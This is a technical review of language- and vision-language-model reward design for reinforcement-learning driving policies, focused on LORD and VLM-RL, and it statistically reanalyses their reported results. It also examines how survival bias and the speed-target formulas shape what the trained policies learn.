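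The search can also miss rare dangers even when the fitness function includes them. A policy that crashes in 1 per cent of drives has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 test drives without a crash. If all 16 programs in a round produce policies like this, at least one will almost certainly finish its tests without a crash, and the search will pick it, so the winner will look safer than it is. Testing the winner on new drives would correct that estimate, but to help the search find a safer policy, every candidate would need much longer tests.

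Human raters have the same difficulty. They can recognise dangers that nobody wrote into a formula, such as passing too close to a cyclist, but only if those dangers appear in the videos they watch.

### Driving systems since REvolve

Much of the later work outside driving changes how the search is organised. *R^2E* (2026), for example, gives several copies of a language model different roles instead of sampling them all the same way. Work on driving has focused more on feedback and cost.

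*LearningFlow* (2025) revises the reward between phases of training for urban driving. Its language model receives the success, collision and timeout rates, along with the history of each reward term. The timeout rate helps identify a car that avoids collisions by standing still. Another group of language-model agents chooses the traffic conditions for the next phase, so the policy can begin with easier ones.

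Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025) object in *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* that LearningFlow makes these two choices separately, so the reward may not suit the traffic. Their system, OGR, has vision-language models plan the two together and gives them images as well as numbers. They apply it in CARLA to overtaking, merging and intersections without traffic lights. People can add variables for the reward code to use, which partly addresses the problem of missing inputs. But the fitness function is the task success rate, so the search still doesn't favor a policy that succeeds with a wide margin of safety over one that succeeds with a near miss.

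Changing the reward during training takes much less compute than training a new policy for every reward program. But the final policy then results from a series of rewards, so an engineer learns less from reading the last one about why the car behaves as it does.

The most detailed evidence about human feedback comes from a racing game. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) gave their system a one-sentence goal of winning races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. They used no fitness function. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten reward programs, and five of them were used to train policies. GPT-4.1 then compared the five policies in pairs, using video and recorded driving data, and a person commented on the winner.

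The baseline was GT Sophy, which races better than top human players and uses a reward that experts had refined over a long time. A new policy counted as valid only if it spent no more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy policies. All ten runs with human comments produced a valid policy, and three of those policies finished higher on average than GT Sophy. When a language model wrote the comments, only three of ten runs produced a valid policy. Most of the others probably failed because they exceeded the limits on contact and time off the track.

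All 200 reward programs from the runs with human comments contained some form of collision term, so forgetting about collisions does not seem to be the main problem. The programs used much the same terms and differed largely in their weights. In a follow-up test, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues adjusted the weights of a weaker program until its rewards closely matched those of the best one. The retrained policy finished higher in races but collided more often. Policies trained on closely matched rewards can therefore still differ in safety.

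The same study measured how well a model can replace a human judge. Two people agreed on the better of two drives 79 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.1's choice matched a person's 74 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The model's agreement fell only to 71 per cent without the video, but to 63 per cent with the video alone, so it evidently relied more on the recorded speeds and positions than on the video.

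*Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Azarafza, Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues, 2026) uses a more recent model, GPT-5.2, for a narrower job. The model reads summaries of CARLA drives and suggests changes to the reward for a steering policy, which a person checks before retraining. The first revision improved some measures of steering but reduced the car's progress, so later revisions adjusted the scale of the reward and its penalties. After three rounds, the policy had the best balance of lane tracking, stable steering and progress.

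Azarafza and colleagues use this reward only to penalise leaving the lane centre and abrupt steering. They leave collision prevention to a separate safety module, which estimates the time to collision during the drive, treats anything under 1.5 seconds as an emergency and can override the learned policy. This division is sensible because the safety module still operates if the reward has an unnoticed fault.

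Language models can also write rewards for finding dangers that a fitness function missed. *AED* (2025) uses such rewards to train other road users to expose weaknesses in a driving policy. The easiest way for them to cause a collision is to drive straight into the car under test, so the reward has to account for who was responsible. Otherwise, the search will mostly find crashes that no driver could have avoided.

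## LORD: rewarding distance from a described collision

A reward written as code can use only the variables that the simulator supplies. A reward based on how well an image matches a sentence doesn't have that limit. Researchers first got this method to work on simulated robots, which they rewarded when images of them matched a description of the finished task. LORD instead describes what the car should avoid and rewards the car for being far from that description.

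### Rewarding a robot for matching a sentence

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used the sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling" to train a simulated humanoid to kneel, without a hand-written formula for the angle of its knees. Their method, VLM-RM, takes a picture of the robot at each step and uses CLIP's similarity between the picture and the sentence as the reward.

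An optional baseline sentence describes the robot in its ordinary state, in this case "a humanoid robot". Let g, b and s be CLIP's vectors for the goal sentence, the baseline sentence and the picture, each scaled to length 1. The reward is

$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert \alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\, s + (1-\alpha)\,s - g \big\rVert^2$$

L is the line through b and g, and proj_L s is the point on that line nearest to s. The formula moves the picture's vector a fraction α of the way to this point, then measures its distance from the goal. The line runs from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling", so moving the vector towards it reduces differences that have little to do with kneeling, such as the colour of the floor. When α = 0, the baseline sentence has no effect and R is the cosine similarity of picture and goal, because the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is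 2 minus twice their cosine similarity.

The main humanoid results used α = 0. For each of eight poses, one researcher watched 100 recordings and counted a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of the steps. The robot succeeded every time at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It succeeded at putting its hands on its hips in 64 per cent of recordings, and never succeeded at standing on one leg or crossing its arms. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP could not distinguish hands on hips or crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that the simulated robot's round feet may make standing on one leg impossible.

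The method was sensitive to the size of the model and the look of the simulator. Three smaller CLIP models failed completely at kneeling, and only the largest publicly available model at the time succeeded. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the success rate for kneeling was 36 per cent. More realistic textures raised it to 91 per cent, and a better camera position then raised it to 100 per cent.

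In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) turned CLIP's similarities into a yes-or-no reward called VLM-SR. The reward is 1 if the picture fits the goal sentence clearly better than it fits a set of other goal sentences, and 0 otherwise. In *RoboCLIP*, Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave a single reward at the end of each episode, equal to the similarity between a video of the episode and either a sentence or a demonstration video.

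### Why a collision is easier to describe than safe driving

In all three methods, the sentence describes a state that the robot should reach. A kneeling robot looks much the same every time. But Ye and colleagues point out that there are endless ways to drive safely, so "drive safely" does not describe any particular picture. A car alone in the left lane, a car in a steady queue and a car halfway through a lane change may all be safe but look quite different.

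A safe frame can also look the same as a dangerous one, because a still picture shows the gap between two cars but not how fast it is closing. A collision in progress is much easier to recognise because two vehicles are touching.

Baumli and colleagues found similar evidence when they trained policies to open apps on a simulated Android phone. Descriptions such as "Screenshot of [app name] on Android" worked better than instructions such as "Open [app name]". They suggest this is because CLIP learned from image captions, which tend to describe what is visible. "Drive safely" is an instruction, and a picture doesn't show everything that determines whether a car is obeying it.

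However, describing what to avoid doesn't specify what the car should achieve. A robot that matches "kneeling" has completed its task, but a car that looks nothing like a collision may not have made any progress. An empty road looks equally unlike a collision whether the car is driving or parked. When Huang and colleagues tried LORD in CARLA, where a car can stop, the trained policy hardly moved the car.

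### Three ways to show the model the road

Ye and colleagues, who work at Bosch, presented LORD at the computer vision conference WACV in 2025. The reward at step t is

$$r_t = 1 - \text{sim}(o_t, \text{goal})$$

where o_t is the observation that the large model receives and the goal is a negative one, a description of a collision. (Ye and colleagues call this an opposite goal, and call a positive goal such as "drive safely" a target goal.) They built three versions, which differ in the form of o_t. The policy's own input is the same in all three, a table of up to 33 vehicles.

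The image version uses CLIP. The simulator, highway-env, normally draws vehicles as plain rectangles and turns them red when they crash. Ye and colleagues replaced the rectangles with realistic pictures of cars and removed the background, much as Rocamonde and colleagues had changed the textures around their humanoid. They also adapted the sentence to "White car collides with a blue car", since the controlled car is white and the others are blue. They report their CLIP model's training data but not its size, which determined whether the humanoid learned to kneel in Rocamonde and colleagues' experiments.

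CLIP receives a crop of 224 by 224 pixels centred on the car. The drawing scale is 10 pixels per metre, so the crop shows a square of road about 22 metres across. Assuming the controlled car is 5 metres long, a vehicle ahead comes into view only when the gap to it is about 9 metres. If the car is closing at 10 metres per second, it covers that gap in less than a second, which is less than the time between two decisions. The policy can still learn to brake earlier, because training teaches it which situations tend to lead to low rewards later. But on open road, most of the pictures CLIP scores contain little besides the white car.

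The video version gives the S3D model the latest 30 frames, recorded at 15 frames per second, so it can account for movement. S3D learned from short clips of people doing everyday tasks, which look very different from a motorway seen from above. The reward is also slow to reflect a crash, because the clip covers two seconds and each decision lasts one. When the car crashes, at least half of the frames come from before its last decision.

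The text version uses a written description of the scene instead of images. A program checks vehicles in the same lane and the lanes on either side, up to the distance the car would cover in five seconds. It calculates the time to collision with each one from their distances and speeds. If the car will hit a vehicle in its own lane within five seconds, the program writes a sentence such as "A collision will be happening in 3s." If not, it writes "No foreseeable collision in 5s." It can also warn that changing lanes would cause a collision. SentenceBERT, a language model that turns sentences into vectors, then compares this description with "a collision is happening".

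The difficult part of judging danger is therefore done before the language model receives any input. An engineer could use the calculated time directly, for example in a reward that rises from 0 to 1 as the time to collision goes from zero to five seconds. This formula would always give a lower reward for a more urgent danger. SentenceBERT does not guarantee this, because "in 1s" and "in 4s" differ by a single character, and even the reassuring sentence contains the word "collision". Ye and colleagues did not compare the text version with a direct formula, so their results do not show that the language model adds anything to the calculation.

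Ye and colleagues checked how the rewards vary between situations by plotting them against the distance to the nearest vehicle ahead and the difference in speed, with collisions marked. All three versions gave lower rewards to collisions with a vehicle ahead. Among frames without a collision, the reward also tended to fall as the time to collision got shorter, most clearly when the car was close behind a slower vehicle. The rewards therefore contain some information about danger. However, the researchers did not plot rewards for "drives safely", so the plots cannot show that the negative goal is more informative.

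### Results in highway-env

Ye and colleagues trained every policy on a four-lane road at traffic density 2. They tested the policies there and on two five-lane roads, at densities 2.5 and 3. Each test had 17 drives with different random seeds, and a drive succeeded if the car lasted 30 steps without a collision.

They compared LORD with two other policies trained by reinforcement learning. One was GRAD, a system by Xi and Sukthankar (2022). Its reward is 0.2 for every step survived plus a speed bonus, which rises from 0 at 20 metres per second to 0.8 at 40. The other received a constant reward at every step.

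The paper gives success rates as percentages. With 17 drives per test, they correspond to these counts:

| Reward | 4 lanes, density 2 | 5 lanes, density 2.5 | 5 lanes, density 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GRAD | 16 | 15 | 10 |
| Constant | 17 | 15 | 9 |
| LORD, image | 17 | 15 | 11 |
| LORD, video | 17 | 15 | 14 |
| LORD, text | 17 | 16 | 10 |

The paper reports that in the densest traffic, the image version beat GRAD by 5.89 percentage points and the video version beat it by 23.53. These gaps amount to one drive and four drives, respectively.

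These counts are too small to establish that LORD is safer than GRAD or the constant reward. The widest gap is between the video version, with 14 successes, and the constant reward, with 9. By Fisher's exact test, two equally safe policies would differ by at least this much about 14 per cent of the time. For the smaller gap between the video version and GRAD, the figure is about 26 per cent.

Comparing the policies seed by seed could give a clearer answer if they all faced the same 17 traffic situations. In the most favourable case, the video policy completed every drive that the constant-reward policy completed, plus five more. Even then, all five differences would favour the same policy by chance one time in 16. The video version is also the best of three, and its lead appears in only one of the three tests.

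The perfect scores on the training road are also weaker evidence than they look, because a policy that crashes in 16 per cent of drives still has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 17 in a row. The seeds vary only the test drives, and Ye and colleagues report one result per reward, although two training runs with the same reward can produce noticeably different policies.

The remaining comparison is with *DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023), in which a language model, GPT-3.5, drives the car using descriptions of similar situations from earlier drives. Each decision took 5 to 10 seconds. Ye and colleagues list DiLu's success rates as 70, 65 and 35 per cent. None of these is possible with 17 drives, so they evidently took the figures from the DiLu paper, where each test had ten scenarios.

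The DiLu paper also reports a test of GRAD, again on the four-lane road at density 2. Wen and colleagues found a success rate of 69 per cent after 600,000 training episodes, whereas Ye and colleagues found 94 per cent. Because these results for the same method on nominally the same road differ by 25 percentage points, comparing a figure from one paper with a figure from the other is unreliable. LORD probably does crash less often than DiLu did, given the large gap between their results, but DiLu used GPT-3.5, which was already an old model when LORD appeared, so its results are weak evidence of how a current language model would drive.

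### Comparing the collision with "drives safely"

The main evidence for the negative goal comes from an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a system to see how much it matters. Ye and colleagues replaced the collision sentence with one describing safe driving, and rewarded similarity to it instead of distance from it. The new sentence was "White car drives safely" in the image and video versions and "Ego is driving safely" in the text version, where "ego" means the controlled car.

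| Observation and goal | 4 lanes, density 2 | 5 lanes, density 2.5 | 5 lanes, density 3 | Total of 51 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Image, collision | 17 | 15 | 11 | 43 |
| Image, safe driving | 12 | 8 | 5 | 25 |
| Video, collision | 17 | 15 | 14 | 46 |
| Video, safe driving | 17 | 13 | 10 | 40 |
| Text, collision | 17 | 16 | 10 | 43 |
| Text, safe driving | 17 | 13 | 4 | 34 |

The collision sentence never did worse. If the two policies in the image version were equally safe, chance variation in the test drives would produce a gap as wide as 43 to 25 less than once in a thousand comparisons. The text result is borderline, and the video result could easily be due to chance.

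The policy trained with the constant reward succeeded in 41 of its 51 drives, even though that reward contained no information about the road. The policy that CLIP rewarded for resembling "White car drives safely" did much worse, so something in the sentence's scores encouraged the car to drive dangerously.

Ye and colleagues suggest that the car learned to accelerate but not to avoid collisions. This fits the scores they gave every test drive using GRAD's reward, which is higher for faster cars. On the training road, the safe-driving image policy averaged 10.03 and the collision policy 9.75, even though the safe-driving policy crashed in 5 of its 17 drives and so had less time to collect points.

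The result therefore supports using LORD's reward over the positive-goal reward. It does not show that the choice of sentence explains the result, because the formula also changed. One policy received 1 minus a similarity and the other received a similarity, and these quantities differ greatly in size.

### How a positive reward pays for survival

Cosine similarity is never more than 1, so LORD's reward is never negative, and in practice it is usually well above 0. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) used CLIP to judge image captions and reported similarities generally between about 0 and 0.4. If similarities in highway-env fall in the same range, the image version's reward is between 0.6 and 1 at every step.

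A crash in highway-env ends the episode and cuts off all later rewards, so a reward like this discourages crashing even if the model's scores are meaningless.

An example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the similarity to "White car collides with a blue car" is 0.20 on open road, 0.24 when the car is close behind another and 0.30 in the frame where it crashes. These are assumed values, chosen to lie within the range that Hessel and colleagues observed. A training drive lasts up to 60 steps. Without discounting, the total rewards are:

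| Drive | LORD: 1 − similarity | Constant reward of 0.8 | Minus the similarity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Open road for 60 steps | 48.0 | 48.0 | −12.0 |
| Close behind another car for 60 steps | 45.6 | 48.0 | −14.4 |
| Open road, then a crash at step 30 | 23.9 | 24.0 | −6.1 |
| Crash at step 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.3 |

Under LORD's reward, crashing at step 30 lowers the total reward by 24.1 points compared with a full drive on open road. The 30 lost steps account for 24.0 of those points. CLIP's low score for the crash accounts for the other 0.1, because it applies to a single frame before the episode ends.

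The scores before a crash matter more. Following another car too closely for the whole drive lowers the total score by 2.4 points, which a constant reward would not do. This is a form of reward shaping that discourages the policy from getting close to other cars before any crash has taken place. But with these numbers, that penalty is only as large as the loss of three steps of open road.

The last column shows what would happen without the "1 −" in the formula. Every step would have a negative reward, and the best policy would be to crash immediately. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this termination bias, and calls the opposite effect of positive rewards survival bias. The *Rewards* page of Farama's highway-env documentation forbids negative rewards because they can encourage a car to crash on purpose. According to the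 same page, adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the best policy, but this is true only if every episode lasts equally long. In highway-env, a crash shortens the episode, so the constant matters.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal et al., 2018) described the same problem in imitation learning, where a network learns to recognise expert behaviour and its output becomes the reward. If that reward is always positive, the policy gains by prolonging the episode, regardless of how well the network tells good behaviour from bad. Kostrikov and colleagues note that this makes it hard to credit a policy's success to the learned reward.

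Rocamonde and colleagues ran into this problem with CLIP. One of their simpler tests was CartPole, in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright and the episode normally ends when the pole falls. They removed that ending because any positive reward would otherwise have taught the policy to balance the pole. Every episode lasted 200 steps instead, so the policy could do well only if CLIP's scores distinguished an upright pole from a fallen one.

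LORD's tests have no such safeguard. A similar experiment on the highway would continue the drive to step 60 after a crash, giving the wrecked car the crash frame's score at each remaining step. With the assumed similarities, the drive that crashes at step 30 would then total 44.9 points, only 3.1 below the full drive on open road, and all of that difference would come from CLIP's scores. Adding a constant to the reward would no longer matter, because it would raise every drive's total by the same amount.

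The constant-reward policy, a rough test of what rewarding survival alone can achieve, completed 41 of 51 drives, compared with 43, 46 and 43 for the three versions of LORD. Rewarding survival can therefore explain most of LORD's success at avoiding collisions, without a language or vision model. The models may help, as the video version's 14 successes in dense traffic suggest, but the tests are too small to show it.

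### Why the ablation favours the collision sentence

The positive goal also rewards survival if its similarities are above zero, but much less per step. If CLIP's similarity to "White car drives safely" is typically about 0.2, the reward is about 0.2 per step, compared with about 0.8 under the collision sentence. This makes the policy more likely to take risks whenever risky behaviour happens to score higher.

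Suppose the model makes the same mistake with both sentences, and raises the reward by 0.05 per step for a risky style of driving. With the collision sentence, steady driving earns 0.80 per step and risky driving 0.85. With the safe-driving sentence, they earn 0.20 and 0.25. If a crash happens halfway through the drive on average, the risky style has the higher expected total as long as its probability of crashing is below

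$$p = 2\left(1 - \frac{r_{\text{steady}}}{r_{\text{risky}}}\right)$$

The value of p is about 12 per cent for the collision sentence and 40 per cent for the safe-driving sentence. The same scoring error can therefore justify more than three times as many crashes with the safe-driving sentence, only because each step of survival is worth less.

This could explain much of the ablation, including why the policy with the safe-driving image drove faster and crashed more. It does not rule out Ye and colleagues' explanation. The collision sentence may also produce fewer such errors, because a collision is easier to recognise. Both effects would lower the success rate of the policy with the positive goal, and the experiment cannot separate them.

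A fairer test would add a constant to the positive goal's reward so that both rewards have the same average. With the similarities assumed here, that means using 0.6 plus the similarity to "White car drives safely". If the policy trained on the collision sentence still drove clearly better, the wording would be the likely reason. Training a policy on 1 minus the similarity to an irrelevant sentence, such as "a bowl of fruit", would also help. Surviving longer would increase the total reward there too, so if that policy drove as well as LORD's, the description of a collision would be contributing nothing.

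### Adding a reward for speed

A constant reward for survival is the same at any speed, so a policy that receives only this reward has no incentive to drive faster. On the training road, the constant-reward policy completed every drive and covered an average of 610 metres in 30 seconds. Its average speed was therefore 20.3 metres per second, barely above the lowest speed available to it.

The three versions of LORD also completed every drive on this road. The video version averaged 21.0 metres per second, the text version 22.7 and the image version 23.1. These differences suggest the models' scores affect how the car drives. One possible reason is that overtaking brings the car to emptier road, where the scene looks less like a collision. In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, the car passes all the vehicles in the lane to its left and then moves into that lane, where it has more space.

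Still, all three were much closer to the minimum speed than GRAD, which averaged at least 31 metres per second. Ye and colleagues attributed the difference to GRAD's speed bonus and tested this explanation by adding a speed reward to the text version of LORD.

| Reward | Successes, 4 lanes, density 2 | Distance (m) | Successes, 5 lanes, density 3 | Distance (m) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LORD, text | 17 | 682 | 10 | 493 |
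| LORD, text, with speed reward | 16 | 926 | 11 | 716 |
| GRAD | 16 | 930 | 10 | 665 |

The speed reward worked as expected. On the training road, it increased the distance driven by more than a third but led to one crash in 17 drives. In the densest traffic, the combined policy went 52 metres further than GRAD on average and completed one more drive. LORD evidently drove slowly because its reward left out speed, and adding a simple hand-written term corrected this.

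The combined policy is also very similar to GRAD in its results and its reward. Each reward has a speed term and a positive amount for surviving, and the main difference may be the size of that amount. Under GRAD's reward, a car driving at 20 metres per second for all 60 steps earns 12 points, while one driving at 40 and crashing halfway earns about 30. If the text score is worth about 0.8 per step and the speed term is the same as GRAD's, both drives earn about 48 under the combined reward, so speed makes up for a crash less easily.

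An engineer could get the same effect by raising GRAD's constant from 0.2 to 0.8. Ye and colleagues did not try this, so there is no way to tell whether the extra 52 metres came from the language model's scores or a larger reward for staying on the road.

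## VLM-RL: pairing a goal with its opposite

LORD's reward depends on one sentence, which describes what the car should avoid. VLM-RL adds a sentence describing what it should seek. Huang and colleagues compare the idea to a cooking lesson in which the teacher describes both a well-cooked steak and a burnt one. They call the two sentences a contrasting language goal:

- The positive goal is "the road is clear with no car accidents".
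- The negative goal is "two cars have collided with each other on the road".

Both sentences describe something that a picture can show, which suits CLIP better than an instruction such as "drive safely".

### Subtracting one similarity from the other

The raw score for a picture o is

$$R_{\text{CLG}} = \alpha\,\text{sim}(o, \text{positive}) - \beta\,\text{sim}(o, \text{negative})$$

The weights α and β add up to 1, and Huang and colleagues set both to 0.5. The raw score is then half the difference between the two similarities.

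Suppose a frame has a similarity of 0.20 to the clear-road sentence and 0.24 to the collision sentence. With both weights at 0.5, its raw score is 0.10 − 0.12, or −0.02. If a change in lighting raised both similarities by 0.05, the score would still be −0.02, whereas LORD's reward would fall by 0.05. Subtraction therefore removes some of the variation unrelated to danger, though an equal change in both similarities cancels completely only when the weights are equal.

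The same thing is visible in the vectors. If u is the picture's vector and p and n are the vectors of the two sentences, all scaled to length 1, the raw score is

$$R_{\text{CLG}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,u \cdot (p - n)$$

Only the difference between the two sentences matters. Anything they share, such as mentions of a road and cars, largely cancels out.

The CLIP model is ViT-bigG-14, which has over a billion parameters and learned from 2.32 billion pairs of images and English text. Huang and colleagues leave it unchanged throughout training.

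### From the score to a target speed

The policy never receives the raw score as its reward. The program first limits it to the range from −0.03 to 0, then rescales it to lie between 0 and 1:

$$m = \frac{\text{clip}(R_{\text{CLG}}, -0.03,\ 0) + 0.03}{0.03}$$

A raw score of −0.02 becomes 0.01/0.03, or 0.33. The rescaled score m then sets a target speed, as a fraction of the top speed:

$$v_{\text{target}} = m \times v_{\max}$$

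With a score of 0.33, the target is a third of top speed. The speed factor measures how close the car's actual speed v is to the target:

$$r_{\text{speed}} = 1 - \frac{|v - v_{\text{target}}|}{v_{\max}}$$

Finally, the program multiplies this by three other factors, each between 0 and 1:

$$r = r_{\text{speed}} \cdot f_{\text{center}} \cdot f_{\text{angle}} \cdot f_{\text{stability}}$$

These factors are higher when the car is near the lane centre, points along the road and holds a steady position in its lane. Because the factors multiply, a car can't make up for bad lane-keeping by driving at the right speed. If the lane-centre factor is 0.2, the reward is at most 0.2. Under a weighted sum such as Chen-SAC's, extra speed can offset almost any other fault.

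None of the three lane factors depends on other vehicles, so CLIP's score is the only part of the product that can respond to traffic before a crash. It can do so only by changing the target speed.

Huang and colleagues chose the limits of −0.03 and 0 by experiment. A change of only 0.03 in the raw score moves the target from a standstill to top speed. A raw score of 0 means the frame fits both sentences equally well, so the target can reach top speed even when the frame looks no more like a clear road than a crash.

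The full formula multiplies the product by a weight, which the paper doesn't give, and adds a reward of 1 for completing the task. It has no collision penalty, but in *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang and colleagues retrain VLM-RL with the penalty removed, so at least the version used there had one.

Pseudocode in the appendix doesn't match these equations. One listing replaces the rescaling with 1 minus the clipped score, which would put the target at or above top speed in every frame. Another multiplies the top speed by the raw score, which would make the target negative whenever the score is negative. In the paper's reward traces, a car that stops behind an obstacle gets a high reward and a car that races towards it gets almost none, which fits the equations in the main text.

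### Scoring stored frames later

Running a billion-parameter network at every simulator step would slow training, so VLM-RL first stores each frame in the replay buffer with a temporary reward of 0. When CLIP later scores a batch of frames, VLM-RL replaces each zero with the product.

Scoring a frame later doesn't change its reward, because the record includes the vehicle's speed and position and CLIP doesn't change during training. But SAC might learn from a record that still contains a zero in place of the reward. In the pseudocode, the program avoids this by scoring each batch just before using it.

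### Why the score acts as a speed command

The table shows the speed factor for a car with an assumed top speed of 30 km/h, chosen to keep the numbers simple.

| Raw score | Rescaled score | Target (km/h) | Factor when parked | Factor at 10 km/h | Factor at 30 km/h |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −0.14 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| −0.03 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| −0.02 | 0.33 | 10 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 |
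| −0.01 | 0.67 | 20 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1 | 30 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |

Every row has a speed at which the factor equals 1, though the table has no column for that speed, 20 km/h, when the raw score is −0.01. For any m between 0 and 1, a car driving at m × v_max makes |v − v_target| zero and earns the full factor. The highest available reward is therefore the same in every scene, however closely the scene resembles a collision.

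The score therefore acts as a target speed. A car that moves from a scene scoring 0.33 to one scoring 1 gains nothing directly from the higher score, and it has to drive three times as fast to keep the same reward. If its speed doesn't match the target, it can even get a lower reward in the safer-looking scene. A car doing 15 km/h on a road that scores 1 has a speed factor of 0.5, while a car doing 10 km/h in the scene that scores 0.33 has a factor of 1.

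In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang and colleagues similarly describe the formula as permitting higher speeds when scores are higher and lowering the target speed when risk is perceived, to zero in critical situations. *Physics-Informed Reward Framework for Vision-Language Driven Safe Autonomous Driving* (2026), which reuses VLM-RL's two sentences and its limits, also describes speed as "directly adjusted according to the semantic score".

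A trace in the VLM-RL paper shows the effect over a whole drive. The car approaches a stationary vehicle at about 25 km/h, slows to 5 km/h, stops, waits, and sets off again when the other vehicle leaves. The similarity to the clear-road sentence falls and then recovers, while the similarity to the collision sentence rises and then falls. The final reward nevertheless stays high, dipping only when the car brakes a little late and when it accelerates too hard.

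According to the paper's Theorem 1, a policy trained to maximise the raw score will move towards the positive goal and away from the negative one, provided that CLIP's vectors accurately capture what the pictures and sentences mean. That assumption is large, and even if it holds, the conclusion is too strong. If similarity to the positive goal rose from 0.20 to 0.30 and similarity to the negative goal rose from 0.24 to 0.29, the raw score would rise even though the picture had become more like a collision. More importantly, the policy actually learns from the product, which the theorem doesn't cover.

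The appendix also proves that a small change in the picture's vector can cause only a small change in the raw score. Huang and colleagues conclude from this that two goals are more robust than one, but their bound is the same for a single goal. The rescaling also divides by 0.03, so within the limits it makes any disturbance in the raw score about 33 times larger.

### What the speed command does to the incentives

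A safer scene can still help the policy indirectly. A crash ends the episode and cuts off rewards of up to 1 per step, as it does under LORD. A car also can't change speed instantly, so if the score drops from 1 to 0 while the car is at top speed, the speed factor falls to 0 and recovers only as the car brakes. A policy that slows down in advance, or avoids situations where the score changes abruptly, loses less reward.

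VLM-RL's reward gives the car no direct incentive to get out of a bad situation. If the car is stuck behind a slow lorry, pulling out onto emptier road should raise the reward under LORD, because the scene looks less like a collision. Under VLM-RL, the car can earn the full reward by staying behind the lorry at the low speed the score sets. Only the reward for completing the task would favour overtaking.

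Errors in CLIP's scores also affect the two methods differently. If CLIP wrongly scores a scene as safe, LORD rewards the car for reaching that scene, while VLM-RL rewards it for driving fast through it. If CLIP gives an open road a low score, the car gets more reward under VLM-RL by driving very slowly.

The incentive to move at all depends on the score, because a parked car's speed factor is 1 − m. On a road that scores 1, parking earns nothing. A car that drives at the target speed and crashes halfway would earn half the full reward, so there VLM-RL fails Knox and colleagues' parked-car check. If the road scores 0.33 throughout, parking earns 0.67 per step, which beats crashing halfway. The result of the check thus depends on how CLIP happens to score an ordinary street. (These figures ignore discounting and the rule that ends an episode after 90 seconds at less than 1 km/h.)

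### The experiment in Town 2

Huang and colleagues trained VLM-RL and 13 baselines in CARLA's Town 2, a small European-style town with single-lane roads and T-junctions. The simulator's autopilot drove twenty other cars. The program chose routes at random between 101 points. The team trained each policy for a million steps with each of three random seeds.

They then tested the policies on ten fixed routes. The training figures below come from the end of each run, while the test figures come from each run's best checkpoint. Choosing the best checkpoint probably makes all the methods look somewhat better than they are.

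| Reward | Training speed (km/h) | Training distance per episode (m) | Training collision rate | Test speed (km/h) | Test success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VLM-RL | 17.4 | 1,780 | 0.68 | 19.3 | 0.93 |
| REvolve | 17.6 | 671 | 0.76 | 18.4 | 0.83 |
| ChatScene-SAC | 17.4 | 717 | 0.88 | 17.7 | 0.73 |
| LORD-Speed | 18.1 | 817 | 0.92 | 18.9 | 0.67 |
| REvolve Auto | 17.3 | 485 | 0.83 | 17.2 | 0.63 |
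| ChatScene-PPO | 14.1 | 248 | 0.83 | 15.3 | 0.63 |
| Chen-SAC | 19.9 | 148 | 0.12 | 21.4 | 0.08 |
| ASAP-RL | 2.86 | 4.0 | 0.21 | 1.25 | 0 |
| RoboCLIP | 0.47 | 34 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0 |
| VLM-SR | 0.31 | 5.6 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0 |
| TIRL-PPO | 0.26 | 3.0 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0 |
| VLM-RM | 0.15 | 7.5 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0 |
| LORD | 0.08 | 4.9 | 0.095 | 0.17 | 0 |
| TIRL-SAC | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.013 | 0.37 | 0 |

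VLM-RL succeeded on 93 per cent of test routes, yet 68 per cent of its training episodes contained a collision. The difference is mostly due to distance, since a training episode can last 3 kilometres and a test route appears to average only about 210 metres. That average comes from tests on empty roads, where VLM-RL, ChatScene-SAC and REvolve each completed every route and covered about 2.1 kilometres, apparently in total. At the end of training, VLM-RL crashed once every 2.6 kilometres, close to its test rate of about one failure every 3 kilometres.

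Distance per crash is also a fairer way to compare VLM-RL with the other rewards. In training, REvolve and LORD-Speed each drove about 0.9 kilometres per crash, and ChatScene-SAC about 0.8. VLM-RL went roughly three times as far, a much bigger advantage than it appears to have from the collision rates of 0.68 and 0.76. It still drove terribly, though, crashing every few kilometres.

The paper's headline figures, a 10.5 per cent reduction in collision rate and a 104.6 per cent increase in route completion, match comparisons with two different baselines. VLM-RL's collision rate was 0.68, compared with 0.76 for REvolve, and it completed 4.4 routes per training episode, compared with 2.15 for LORD-Speed. This choice of baselines doesn't especially favour VLM-RL, since the increase in completed routes would be 132 per cent against REvolve and the reduction in collisions would be 26 per cent against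 LORD-Speed.

VLM-RL's test lead over REvolve is less certain. With three seeds and one drive per route, each method had 30 test drives, and the success rates correspond to 28 successful drives for VLM-RL and 25 for REvolve. By Fisher's exact test, two equally good methods would differ by at least this much about 42 per cent of the time.

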